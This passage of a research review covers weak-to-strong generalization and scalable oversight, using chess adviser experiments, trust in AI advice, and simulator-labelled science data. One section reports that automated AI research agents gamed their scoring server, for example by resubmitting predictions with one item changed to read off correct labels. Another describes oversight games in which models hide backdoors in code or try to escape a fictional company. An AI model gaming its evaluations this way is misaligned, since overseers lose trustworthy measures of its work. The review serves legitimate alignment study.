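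Zane took the first game as modestly good news but doubted that it would carry over to AI systems. The gap in skill was smaller than he had wanted, and a hostile AI system would be unlikely to rescue its victim by accident and would have many more opportunities to deceive. The second game worried him more because the liars seemed to have gained a larger advantage as the gap widened. The advisers could not discuss lines beyond one or two moves with Max, so they had to argue from general principles, which can support a bad move as easily as a good one.

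He also blamed the short time and Max's confusion about chess notation. One reader disagreed, arguing that people who rely on AI advisers will also be confused and short of time, so the experiment should include both. Another replied that a complete beginner would lose even with three honest advisers. A game with only honest advisers would have helped settle this, but Zane never organized more than two games.

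### Written debates over a single move

Richard Willis tried a simpler test in November 2023. *AI debate* presents two chess positions, each with two imaginary AI advisers recommending different moves. Willis wrote the arguments for both sides himself and asked readers to choose a move without using an engine and, if possible, without moving the pieces.

In the first debate, which used fixed arguments, three of the five readers who answered chose the weaker move, including the one who reported the highest rating, 2100. One of the two who chose correctly did so mainly because the other move looked more natural and he guessed that Willis had used a computer to find a surprising one. Two right answers out of five is about what guessing would produce. Willis conceded that he had chosen the position badly, because both moves leave the same side ahead and the difference between them is small.

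In the second debate, the engine scored White about two pawns ahead after the honest adviser's move and about two pawns behind after the liar's. Readers could also ask the advisers questions. One reader, who estimated his rating at about 1450, questioned both at length and then chose the liar with 75 percent confidence. He had accepted the liar's claim that Black could not make a certain capture, and none of his questions tested it. Even after the engine showed him the refutation, he could not see why Black was winning in the position six moves later. He concluded that he had been far too confident.

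In his account of the first debate, he began by favoring the honest adviser, then lost confidence in it because it had overlooked a strong reply he had found himself. Part of the difficulty was that he could not check either side's analysis beyond about three moves, so he had to choose whichever adviser was more persuasive. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) similarly concludes that real engines often recommend lines too long for most players to follow.

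A reader rated about 1400 leaned toward the honest adviser both times because the liars had not covered all of the opponent's replies. That clue might not work again, because neither adviser in the first debate mentioned an obvious recapture, as the strongest reader noticed. Willis had left it out only to keep the text short.

An adviser may be able to deceive without saying anything false. Chris Land, a FIDE Master (one of the lower titles for strong players), commented that people usually play a weak move because they never saw the strong one. He tests students by asking which of three moves is best when a fourth would give checkmate at once. A deceptive adviser could similarly recommend a weak move by comparing it only with weaker ones. Every comparison would be true, and only someone who knew about the missing move could object. An engine would make this deception easy to detect, since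 it ranks all the legal moves.

### Tournament players and an honest adviser

*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports the largest of these chess experiments, in which nobody lied. It studied 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon in the summer of 2023. Each player evaluated 20 positions from past games by choosing whether White or Black had the advantage and whether it was slight or large. A slight advantage meant an engine score of 0.7 pawns and a large one 2.4, so small errors in the engine's score would rarely have changed the right answer.

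The players worked in two rounds of ten positions. In each round they had eight minutes to answer, then saw one adviser's answers to the same positions and had four minutes to revise their own. One adviser was an International Master who was rated 2335, well above everyone in the experiment, and was right on 75 percent of the positions. The other played only for fun and was right on 15 percent, which is worse than guessing. About half the players knew which adviser they were seeing. The rest knew only that the two were equally likely. One answer, drawn at random, paid $10 if correct.

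About three quarters of the answers stayed the same after the advice. In some of these cases the player already agreed with the adviser, but in many the player did not. When players knew the advice came from the master and disagreed with it, the lower-rated half kept their own answer 47 percent of the time and the higher-rated half 53 percent. If the players' mistakes were unrelated to the master's, he was right in roughly three quarters of his disagreements with the lower-rated players, and they were right in about one in eight.

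The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the master's advice. The last column shows how many more percentage points players would have gained if they had always followed advisers who were right more often than they were and ignored all others.

| Players | Before | After | Gain missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated half | 41.2 | 50.8 | 22.0 |
| Lower-rated half | 32.9 | 42.5 | 30.0 |

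Both groups improved by 9.6 points, although the lower-rated players had more to gain and so lost more by keeping their own answers. Bouacida and colleagues had not planned to calculate this loss before the experiment, because they had not expected players to ignore so much advice, so it deserves less weight than the other results. Their planned tests found no significant evidence that good advice narrowed the gap between the groups, but the sample was only large enough to detect a large effect.

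Players who did not know which adviser they had showed no sign that they could tell the master's answers from the amateur's. They saw only the answers, without reasons or a chance to ask questions, so this result is a baseline for experiments in which advisers can explain their answers.

It is unclear why the players kept their answers. Bouacida and colleagues suggest overconfidence or a wish to stay in control, but players who expressed a stronger preference for control did not keep their answers more often. Having answered first may also have made them reluctant to change, though Bouacida and colleagues say it is uncertain whether answering first makes people more or less willing to take advice. In Miller and colleagues' design, the player also commits to a move before hearing the advice.

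The researchers deliberately used a human adviser. Chess players have treated computer analysis as the gold standard since Deep Blue's victory in 1997, so the players in the study might have followed an engine much more readily. That would have raised their scores without showing that they could judge the engine's advice.

### Advisers that are language models

Experiments with language models have found too much trust as well as too little. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people answered 30 questions about science, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got 47 percent right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

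In the first experiment, 123 students were advised by a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much influence it still had. The researchers ran three more experiments, varying whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and whether the adviser was a model or a person.

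With that feedback, helpful models persuaded people 67 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 percent. Without it, consistently unhelpful models persuaded people 48 percent of the time and helpful ones 38 percent, a difference Jones and colleagues treat as no difference in persuasiveness. People relied heavily on the model from the start, rather than gradually coming to trust helpful ones, and relied on it less only after they saw it fail. They also trusted models more than human advisers (83 percent versus 65 percent).

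Arguing for the truth gave an adviser little advantage, and only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Advocates of debate between AI systems hope that true claims are easier to defend in general. The first experiment had only about 40 people in each of its three groups, all undergraduates from one university's psychology participant pool, so the exact percentages could differ in another population. The finding that feedback matters is better supported, since it appeared in more than one experiment.

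People can also rate one kind of adviser above another without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to give to charity after talking to a language model, to a person or to nobody. They rated the models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the people, but donations did not differ across the three groups. This suggests that researchers should record decisions as well as ratings of trust. The experiment cannot show whether participants judged the advice well, because there is no correct amount to donate.

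In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), beginners at Diplomacy, a strategy game of alliances and betrayal, did not blindly follow AI advice. Players may be more cautious than people answering physics questions because they have their own moves in mind and soon see the consequences of what they play. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment here compares the same people in both settings.

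### Learning from stronger programs

People's ability to judge a superhuman program can improve as they study it. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* notes that professional Go players changed their style after AlphaGo, the first program to beat the best of them. Miller and colleagues report, as an anecdote, that top chess players pushed the pawns at the edge of the board more often after seeing AlphaZero do it. They expect such programs to seem less alien as people absorb the programs' ideas.

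Grandmasters have learned from chess engines, which complicates a test of generalization past human level. A grandmaster may now be able to judge a position that none could judge in 2017, so researchers would need to check from time to time that their hardest items are still beyond people. Grandmasters also use ideas they learned from engines when they choose moves without a computer, so a student trained on their choices indirectly learns some of those ideas. That does no harm if the question is whether the student surpasses today's experts. But it makes grandmasters a poor model of supervisors in a field where people have had no superhuman program to learn from.

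### How large an experiment would have to be

Two games are too few to show how often people choose well. Suppose advice from one honest and two lying advisers raises a player's average score from 0.35 to 0.5 per game. Ignoring draws, researchers would need about 170 games with advice and 170 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each advised game took four people two and a half hours, as the first one did, the advised games alone would take 1,700 person-hours.

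Testing people on single positions takes far less time than having them play whole games, and an engine can choose positions where the right decision matters. But a single position can't test an adviser who builds up trust over a series of decisions before lying. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of advice on computer security, used a design that researchers could copy. Each participant did three tasks with a chatbot that gave sound advice and then two with one that gave incorrect advice, and learned about the switch only at the end. In chess, ten or twenty positions with the same advisers would give an adviser time to build trust and then mislead the player, and would still take much less time than a game.

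A series of positions also lets researchers control feedback. In a full game, players can see how earlier suggestions turned out and adjust their trust in the advisers. Jones and colleagues found this to be very important. Someone who takes an AI system's advice on a ten-year research plan may learn nothing about its quality for years. Researchers could show half the participants the engine's evaluation after each position and show the others nothing until the end. The second group would be closer to the situation that worries AI safety researchers, and a good result from the first group alone would be little evidence that people can judge advice without feedback.

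The gap in skill is harder to reproduce. The advisers in Zane's first game were roughly 800 points below the International Master in Lebanon, who disagreed with the engine on a quarter of the positions. An engine could supply the moves for a stronger adviser, but someone would still have to make the bad moves sound convincing, because engines don't produce explanations in words. Zane later suggested giving language models access to chess engines and letting them fill every role, including the player's. That would make large samples possible, but it would measure how well models judge advice, so people would still have to play some of the games. The liars would also have to become good at deceiving people, and none of the liars in these chess experiments had practiced. Alex's most trusted adviser thought he had played his part too badly to reveal much about a superhuman adviser.

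## Numerical simulators as label sources in science

Numerical simulators predict physical quantities, such as how much energy a chemical reaction releases or how hot a city will be in three days, while chess engines and SAT solvers work on systems with exact rules. A simulator's output, like a chess engine's score, comes without a certificate. But researchers can sometimes compare the output with a measurement, which they can't do for a chess engine's score.

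### From equations to a label

Suppose a researcher wants to label the angle of a swinging pendulum after ten seconds. The simulation has four steps:

1. The researcher writes down the governing equations, which give the pendulum's acceleration at each angle.
2. The researcher chooses a time step, for example a hundredth of a second.
3. A solver uses the current angle and speed to calculate both values one time step later, and repeats this 1,000 times.
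4. The program records the final angle, which is the label.

Weather and fluid simulators divide space into a grid and update every cell at each time step. A simulator's output can be a whole trajectory or a single number, such as the energy of a molecule.

A label can be wrong in three ways. Numerical error arises because the computer solves the equations only approximately. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, list its sources as grid spacing, time step length, the simplification of nonlinear terms, and solvers that stop before converging. Parameter error comes from wrong inputs. If the researcher enters a pendulum length 2 percent too long, the calculated period of a small swing will be about 1 percent too long. The third error is missing physics, where the equations leave out an effect that matters. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) uses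 a pair of simulators that differ in this way. For a pendulum, the simpler one includes only gravity, and the more detailed one adds effects such as friction and air resistance.

### What halving the step can and cannot find

Researchers can estimate numerical error without knowing the right answer, by running the simulation again with a smaller step. With a second-order method, the error is roughly proportional to the square of the step size *h*, so halving the step divides the error by four. Let *A* be the exact solution of the equations and *c* an unknown constant. Suppose the simulator gives 1.0400 with step *h* and 1.0100 with half that step:

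*A* + *ch*² = 1.0400

*A* + *ch*²/4 = 1.0100

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ¾*ch*² = 0.0300, so *ch*² = 0.0400 and *A* = 1.0000. The finer run is off by about 0.01. A third run with a quarter of the original step should give about 1.0025. If it doesn't, the steps are still too large for the rule to hold.

Now suppose the equations leave out a force that raises the true answer by 5 percent, to 1.0500. The two runs still give 1.0400 and 1.0100, so the test still estimates an error of about 0.01 for the finer run, although its real error is 0.04. The coarser run happens to be closer to the truth because its numerical error partly cancels the effect of the missing force, so a smaller step makes the label worse. The test also fails to detect a wrong parameter, for the same reason.

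The test has the same weakness as the consistency checks on chess engines, which miss any mistake an engine makes in every version of a position. Only a better set of equations or a measurement can reveal the missing force.

### Energies and forces from quantum chemistry

Quantum chemistry has produced some of the largest collections of simulator labels. The Schrödinger equation determines the energy of a molecule's electrons, but the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Density functional theory (DFT) makes the problem manageable by working with the density of the electrons in space instead of tracking them all together. DFT would be exact if chemists knew the exchange-correlation functional, which gives one component of the energy, but they have to choose among hundreds of approximations to it. A finer grid cannot correct the error from a poor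 choice, so this error is comparable to missing physics.

*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares several approximate functionals with more accurate calculations on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems. The weighted average error was 6.38 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) for the widely used functional B3LYP and 3.23 for ωB97M-V, which takes more computation. It was 2.80 for Skala, the paper's own functional, which a neural network learned from about 400,000 accurate energy differences. The usual target, called chemical accuracy, is about 1 kcal/mol.

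At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the energy difference between two forms of a molecule changes their predicted ratio by a factor of about 5, and an error of 3.2 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of more than 200. Luise and colleagues write that screening programs based on DFT often send too many candidate molecules to the laboratory, where a large share fail. The calculations behind Skala's training data agree with experiment to within 1 kcal/mol, so DFT's typical error against experiment is probably similar to its error against those calculations.

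ωB97M-V's error varies widely around its average. It was about 0.14 kcal/mol for the binding of pairs of molecules in one standard set, but 14.5 kcal/mol for the breakup of artificial molecules. A researcher who used it as an oracle would therefore need a separate error estimate for each kind of item.

Chemists use DFT labels mainly to train neural networks that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms much faster than DFT can. The datasets have grown quickly. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, which took 6.6 billion processor core-hours, or about 47 per label. According to *Zatom-2* (2026), OMat24, a dataset of solid materials, has about 118 million calculations. *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (2025)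 adds over 27 million structures of molecular crystals.

OMol25 uses the functional ωB97M-V, which Levine and colleagues chose because only functionals that need far more computation are consistently more accurate. A network that reproduced every OMol25 label exactly would also reproduce the functional's errors.

The labels can also contain unintended numerical errors. The forces on the atoms of an isolated molecule must add up to zero, so a nonzero total shows that something is wrong. *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?* (Kuryla, Berger et al., 2025) applied this check to seven molecular datasets and found large totals in several of them. It then recalculated the forces for 1,000 structures from each of four datasets, using the same functional and stricter numerical settings. Any error in the functional is the same in both calculations, so the difference between them isolates numerical error.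 The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference in millielectronvolts per ångström (meV/Å), a unit of force.

| Dataset | Typical discrepancy in force labels |
|---|---|
| ANI-1x (larger basis set) | 33.2 |
| Transition1x | 26.9 |
| AIMNet2 | 4.8 |
| SPICE | 1.7 |

The best general-purpose networks have force errors as low as 10 meV/Å, so the labels in the first two datasets are less accurate than the models researchers might test on them. In Transition1x, a few extreme cases cause most of the discrepancy, which falls to 4.0 without them. In ANI-1x, most labels are affected, even though this part of the dataset used a more detailed description of the electrons that was supposed to improve its quality.

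OMol25 passes the check, with total forces of zero to within numerical precision. Levine and colleagues found that ordinary grids produced errors that were significant compared with those of the best networks, so they used a finer grid despite the extra computation. But the total can be zero even when individual forces are wrong, because errors on different atoms can cancel. When Kuryla and colleagues tested settings close to OMol25's, the individual forces were typically off by less than 1 meV/Å in three samples and by 2.2 meV/Å in the fourth.

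### Weather records as an answer key

In weather forecasting, labels combine simulator output with observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a simulator called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). ECMWF's historical record, ERA5, combines an earlier version of the IFS with a large collection of past observations to reconstruct the state of the global atmosphere. Where measurements are sparse, the reconstruction depends more heavily on the simulator.

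Most AI weather models learn from this record. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists ten, including GraphCast, Pangu and Aurora, all trained mainly on ERA5. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, requires participants to train their AI components only on ERA5 from 1979 to 2014, and also uses ERA5 to score them. It excludes 2015 to 2024 from training, so the models cannot have memorized the test answers, though they can still have learned ERA5's systematic errors. The project acknowledges that observations only weakly constrain some parts of the record, including surface rainfall and some climate trends.

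*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored forecasts twice, once against ERA5 and once against the atmospheric states that ECMWF's current forecasting system produces. The results were broadly consistent for the models and variables that appeared in both comparisons. However, both records depend on ECMWF models, and the paper notes that both contain errors.

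The choice of reference data mattered more in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), a study of extreme heat. GenCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, missed record-breaking heat about as often as the IFS when both were scored against the starting state of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. It missed records much less often than the IFS when both were scored against ERA5, the data this version of GenCast was trained on.

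The same study tested two versions of EMOS, a statistical method that corrects the IFS's forecasts. One learned its corrections from ERA5 and the other from the starting states of ECMWF's forecasts. When scored against ERA5 across all temperatures, the ERA5 version beat both AI models trained partly on ECMWF-style forecasting data, while the other version did no better than the uncorrected IFS. Some of the apparent skill therefore came from matching characteristics specific to ERA5.

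The study's main finding held when forecasts were scored against ERA5 instead. The AI models adjusted to ECMWF's operational data still missed fewer heat records than the IFS. Measurements from weather stations would be a more independent test, because no forecasting model produced them.

### Cheap simulators as weak supervisors

Many scientific problems have both a fast, less accurate simulator and a slower, more accurate one, which could serve as the weak supervisor and the oracle. A student would train on the fast simulator's labels and a ceiling model on the slow simulator's labels. Both models would then be scored against the slow simulator's results on new problems.

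Koehler and Thuerey ran an experiment close to this design. They trained neural networks only on the output of a coarse solver and then compared both the networks and the solver with a more accurate reference. Their measure is the ratio

ξ = network's error / coarse solver's error

A ratio below 1 means that the network is more accurate than the solver that produced its training labels. If the reference is treated as a perfect ceiling with zero error, the performance gap recovered (PGR), calculated from errors instead of scores, is 1 − ξ. A network with 80 percent of the solver's error would have a PGR of 0.2.

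One test used Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow in which smooth waves steepen into shocks. The coarse solver cut short a repeated calculation at each step, so its shocks moved incorrectly. The network trained only on the early, smooth part of the flow, where this error was small. In the later part, its shocks followed the accurate solution more closely than the coarse solver's did for some number of steps.

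The network probably succeeded because its structure made the true motion easier to represent than the solver's error. Burns and colleagues give a different explanation for language models, that weak labels bring out an ability from pretraining. The advantage also depends on the problem. In tests on a simpler equation, almost every type of network eventually beat its solver on familiar starting conditions, but only a convolutional network did so on unfamiliar ones. Koehler and Thuerey also point out that if the coarse solver supplied the test answers too, a network that had corrected the solver's errors would score worse for it.

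Chemistry offers a less encouraging case. In *Approaching coupled cluster accuracy with a general-purpose neural network potential*, Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 5 million DFT labels. They then retrained it on about 500,000 labels that approximate coupled-cluster theory, a much more accurate method that is often impractical for molecules of more than a dozen atoms. They wanted to build an accurate network, but their results also let us roughly calculate PGR. DFT is the weak supervisor, the network trained only on DFT labels is the student, and the retrained network stands in for the ceiling. The table gives average errors in kcal/mol against higher-accuracy calculations.

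| Problem set | DFT | Student | Retrained network | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbon reactions (HC7/11) | 16.4 | 19.1 | 2.5 | −0.19 |
| Rearrangements of organic molecules (ISOL6) | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | −0.35 |

The student copied DFT's errors and added some of its own, so its PGR is negative on both sets. This would be expected, because the network learned all its chemistry from DFT and had no better understanding for the labels to bring out. On a third set, which compares different shapes of the same molecule, DFT's error was 1.42, the student's 1.97 and the retrained network's 1.46. The student did worst, but the formula would give it a PGR of almost 14, because the retrained network did no better than DFT and so there was no gap to recover.

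The low-compute labels were still useful for pretraining. On the third set, a network trained only on the high-compute labels had a typical error 23 percent larger than a network pretrained on the low-compute ones. Chemists continue to combine the two kinds. *Transfer Learning Meets Embedded Correlated Wavefunction Theory for Chemically Accurate Molecular Simulations* (Bian and Carter, 2026) studies how calcium and carbonate ions pair up in water. As an initial check, Bian and Carter took a network trained on one DFT approximation and fine-tuned it on data from another. It reproduced the second approximation's results to within 1 kcal/mol. This shows that a network can switch from one label source to another, but a generalization test would have to keep the high-compute labels out of the student's training.

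A better test in chemistry would start with a student that has already learned from accurate calculations or laboratory data, and then train it on DFT labels, which are easier to produce. The experiment would show whether the student drops to DFT's accuracy or keeps what it had learned.

### Language models and simulated physics problems

The student could also be a language model, if a program turned simulations into written questions. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) does this with MuJoCo, a simulator of moving bodies. The program assembles random scenes from parts such as blocks, pulleys and slopes, simulates them, and writes a question about what happens. The student might have to work out a block's speed after three seconds, or work out the block's mass from its speed.

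Some of these questions could be answered correctly with a shortcut. A question about a block sliding on a movable wedge should require the solver to work out how each affects the other, but in some scenes a model can treat both as a single mass and still get the right number. To find these questions, the program simulated each scene again with one part removed or with moving parts fixed together. It discarded questions whose answers did not change, about 15 percent of the total. Training on the unfiltered questions raised the smallest model's accuracy on Physics Olympiad problems from 5.7 to 7.1 percent, while training on the filtered questions raised it to 13.2 percent.

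The models were from Alibaba's open Qwen family. Most of them trained on about 6,400 questions and received a reward whenever their answer was within 5 percent of the simulator's. The team then tested the models on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, none of which came from a simulator. The table gives the percentage of these problems each model answered correctly.

| Model | Simulated questions, before | Simulated questions, after | Olympiad, before | Olympiad, after |
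|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 14.8 | 17.4 | 35.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 8.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 7.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 7.7 | 16.3 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 4.8 | 12.5 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

All five models improved on the Olympiad problems, by the equivalent of three to six questions out of 77. Any single gain of that size could be partly due to chance, but improvement in all five makes a real effect more likely. The largest Qwen2.5 model also rose from 34.4 to 52.3 percent on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian entrance examination.

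The kind of training also mattered. When Prabhudesai and colleagues instead trained the 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 200,000 solutions written by stronger language models, its Olympiad score fell from 19.8 to 15.9 percent. They suspect that imitation changed the model so much that it lost some of its general skills.

This experiment shows that training on simulator labels can improve answers to problems that people wrote. It does not test weak supervision, because the simulator supplied the training signal directly, as Stockfish did for the chess model C1-4B. It also does not go past human level, because the Olympiad problems have known solutions. The 5 percent tolerance would also reward a model that left out a force that changes the answer by 4 percent. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that simulator labels may encode assumptions that fail in the real world.

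The models were also far from the strongest available. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, which found that the best models now solve well-defined textbook-style problems almost perfectly. Errors in the questions, answer keys and grading had hidden much of this ability, and correcting them raised a score on one benchmark from 61.0 to 87.2 percent. Testing strong models therefore requires harder questions, and people already make mistakes when writing answers to the current ones.

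A simulator can generate harder questions by connecting more bodies, until no person could calculate the motion by hand. It can also produce any number of new questions, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers. *ABench-Physics* (2025) includes 100 problems whose numbers can be changed, though it uses equations instead of a simulator. Models' performance was on average 22.5 percent lower on these problems than on its fixed ones, which the paper attributes to memorization.

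A capable model could answer harder simulated questions by writing and running its own simulation. Prabhudesai and colleagues let their models use a simulator and found that the models struggled to write working, accurate code, but stronger models may do much better. To test a model's own judgment of physical systems, a researcher would therefore have to take away its tools.

### Measurements and missing human judgments

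A simulator's equations do not determine the right answer the way the rules of chess do, so a student model that disagrees with the simulator may be right. Researchers can use a measurement, if one exists, to check which is correct. Otherwise, they can only turn to a more compute-intensive simulator, which has errors of its own.

Weather forecasts are unusually easy to check, because thermometers later record the actual temperature, which no forecaster or simulator could have influenced. Most chemistry labels have no such check. Many structures in OMol25 are fragments that a program cut out of larger proteins, or molecules that it deliberately distorted. No laboratory could hold such a fragment still and measure the force on each atom. Simulators are therefore most useful as label sources where their accuracy is hardest to check.

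Human supervisors are also harder to find than in chess, where players of every strength can choose a move in any position. Nobody can look at a molecule of 200 atoms and estimate its energy to within a few kcal/mol, so there are no human labels that are worse than the simulator's but still informative. Researchers could ask simpler questions that experienced chemists do have opinions on, such as which of two reactions is more likely to occur. They could also compare weather forecasters' judgments with station measurements, but forecasters rely on simulators, much as grandmasters have learned from engines.

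If a low-compute simulator replaces the human supervisor, the results may not carry over to human supervision because the two make different kinds of mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Koehler and Thuerey show that the errors of several standard solvers follow regular patterns, but a student model trained on a great deal of human writing may be much better at predicting a chemist's mistakes than those of a coarse-grid simulation.

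## Whether results in rule-governed domains carry over

A training method that gets strong moves from a chess model might not help a model that gives legal advice, and more chess experiments cannot show whether it would. The useful evidence comes from studies that applied the same methods to several kinds of task.

### Three tasks with three best methods

In 2023, Burns and colleagues compared results on language tasks, chess puzzles and ChatGPT preference data. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and every item had two possible answers.

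Plain finetuning on weak labels worked best on the language tasks. On the preference data, the performance gap recovered (PGR) almost never exceeded 0.2, even when supervisor and student were close in size. The table compares plain finetuning with bootstrapping, which passes labels up through models of intermediate size, and lists the method the team found best for each task.

| Task | Plain finetuning (PGR) | Effect of bootstrapping | Best method |
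|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Often above 0.5 for the largest students | Small gain | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | From near 0 to above 0.4 | Large gain, mostly for large students | Bootstrapping |
| ChatGPT preference data | About 0.1 | No gain | Extra finetuning on the conversations, without preference labels |

A researcher who had tested these methods only on chess would have recommended bootstrapping. The rules of chess may not explain why it worked there, because the chess students also had a different training schedule and answer format. Plain finetuning also worked much better on the language tasks than on the preference data, though neither has fixed rules, and Burns and colleagues could not explain the difference.

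### How the confidence loss works

In plain finetuning, the supervisor's label is the target that training pushes the student toward. The confidence loss mixes that label with the answer the student already favors. In simplified form, for a yes-or-no question with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0,

target = (1 − *α*) × supervisor's label + *α* × student's own answer

where *α* sets how much the student's own answer counts. Suppose the supervisor says "yes" and the student gives "yes" a probability of only 0.2, so its own answer is "no". Under plain finetuning the target is 1, and training pushes the student to give up its view. With *α* at 0.75 the target is 0.25, and the student barely has to change. When the two agree on "yes", the target is 1 for any value of *α*.

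The confidence loss helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, but reinforces the student's mistakes if it is usually wrong. That may be why the method did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students, which are less capable. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But it did little or did harm on some language datasets, including ones where larger models scored worse even with correct labels.

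The ranking of the methods also depended on the size of the student. Burns and colleagues tried putting a few weakly labeled examples in the prompt instead of finetuning on them. This worked poorly for small students but matched or beat plain finetuning for the largest. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than either.

Each method seems to need a particular condition. Bootstrapping needs a task where PGR falls as the gap widens, and the confidence loss needs a student whose own predictions are already sound. If so, a researcher could use chess to learn the conditions under which a method works, even if the best method for chess is not the best one in other domains.

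### Methods that AI agents found

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a much larger search for weak-to-strong methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen model with four billion. A separate server held the correct labels and returned a PGR score for each set of predictions the copies submitted.

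Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, or about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000. The 0.97 probably overestimates how well the methods would do on fresh data. As Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test set in effect helped them choose their methods.

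The better evidence comes from two of these methods that the team moved to new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems were right and whether programs were correct. The researchers could adjust a method's settings but could not add or remove parts of it. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, and those were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. The confidence loss similarly depends on the student's own knowledge.

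A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, failed for a related reason. The method in that trial worked roughly as follows:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, in several wordings and with the replies in both orders.
2. Estimate how reliable the weak supervisor's label is for each item.
3. Combine the two into a probability that the label is right.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use its predictions to repeat the estimate twice.

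Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A and is right 70 percent of the time on items like this one. If the strong model gives A only a 10 percent chance of being better, the combined probability is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.21

and the method overrules the supervisor. If the strong model has no opinion and gives A 50 percent, the combined probability is 0.7, and the student learns only what the supervisor already said.

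On Anthropic's own preference data, the untrained model's opinions were too weak to correct many labels. The best version gained half a point, which could easily be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the model's opinions was too crude. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the technical write-up gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data and another method 0.93, so a stronger method might have done better.

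### Scores that bypassed the weak supervisor

The agents also found ways to get a high PGR without help from the supervisor. On mathematics, one agent discovered that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and had the student always choose it. On code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off the results. They also grouped the programs by which language model had probably written them, because some models' programs were correct more often than others'.

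Another trick worked on any yes-or-no task. An agent submitted its predictions, changed a single one and submitted them again. If the PGR went up, the new prediction was right. The agents used this to find the correct labels for items they were least sure about.

Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using these tricks. The team had already tried to remove such patterns from the data, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. They had also set aside a second group of test items, from a different source or of greater difficulty, which should have exposed methods that exploited a quirk of the data. It didn't expose them on mathematics and code because the same patterns held in the harder items.

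Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on chat preferences, where they found fewer such tricks, and used mathematics and code to check transfer. Researchers can easily check answers in mathematics and code, but a capable agent can use the same checks, which is a problem for experiments in rule-governed domains. A chess experiment would have the same problem if the agents searching for methods could run an engine. A high PGR would then show that the agents had a way to look up the answers, and the method would be useless on a task without one.

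### Four oversight games at one gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the overseen model gets stronger. They had language models play games in which one side, the overseer, tries to stop the other side from getting away with something:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify one secret enemy through discussion and votes.
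- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks one.
- **Backdoor Code.** One model hides a flaw in a program, and another inspects the program for anything suspicious.
- **Wargames.** In a fictional AI company, one model tries to escape and another tries to prevent it. A third model narrates events and decides who succeeded.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each game, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. They used the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models' answers, as a rough measure of general ability, and plotted the ratings against it. The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent is 400 Elo points ahead in general ability.

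| Game | Oversight succeeds | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Opponent's skill as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Rises | Rises more slowly |
| Debate | 51.7% | Rises | Stays about level |
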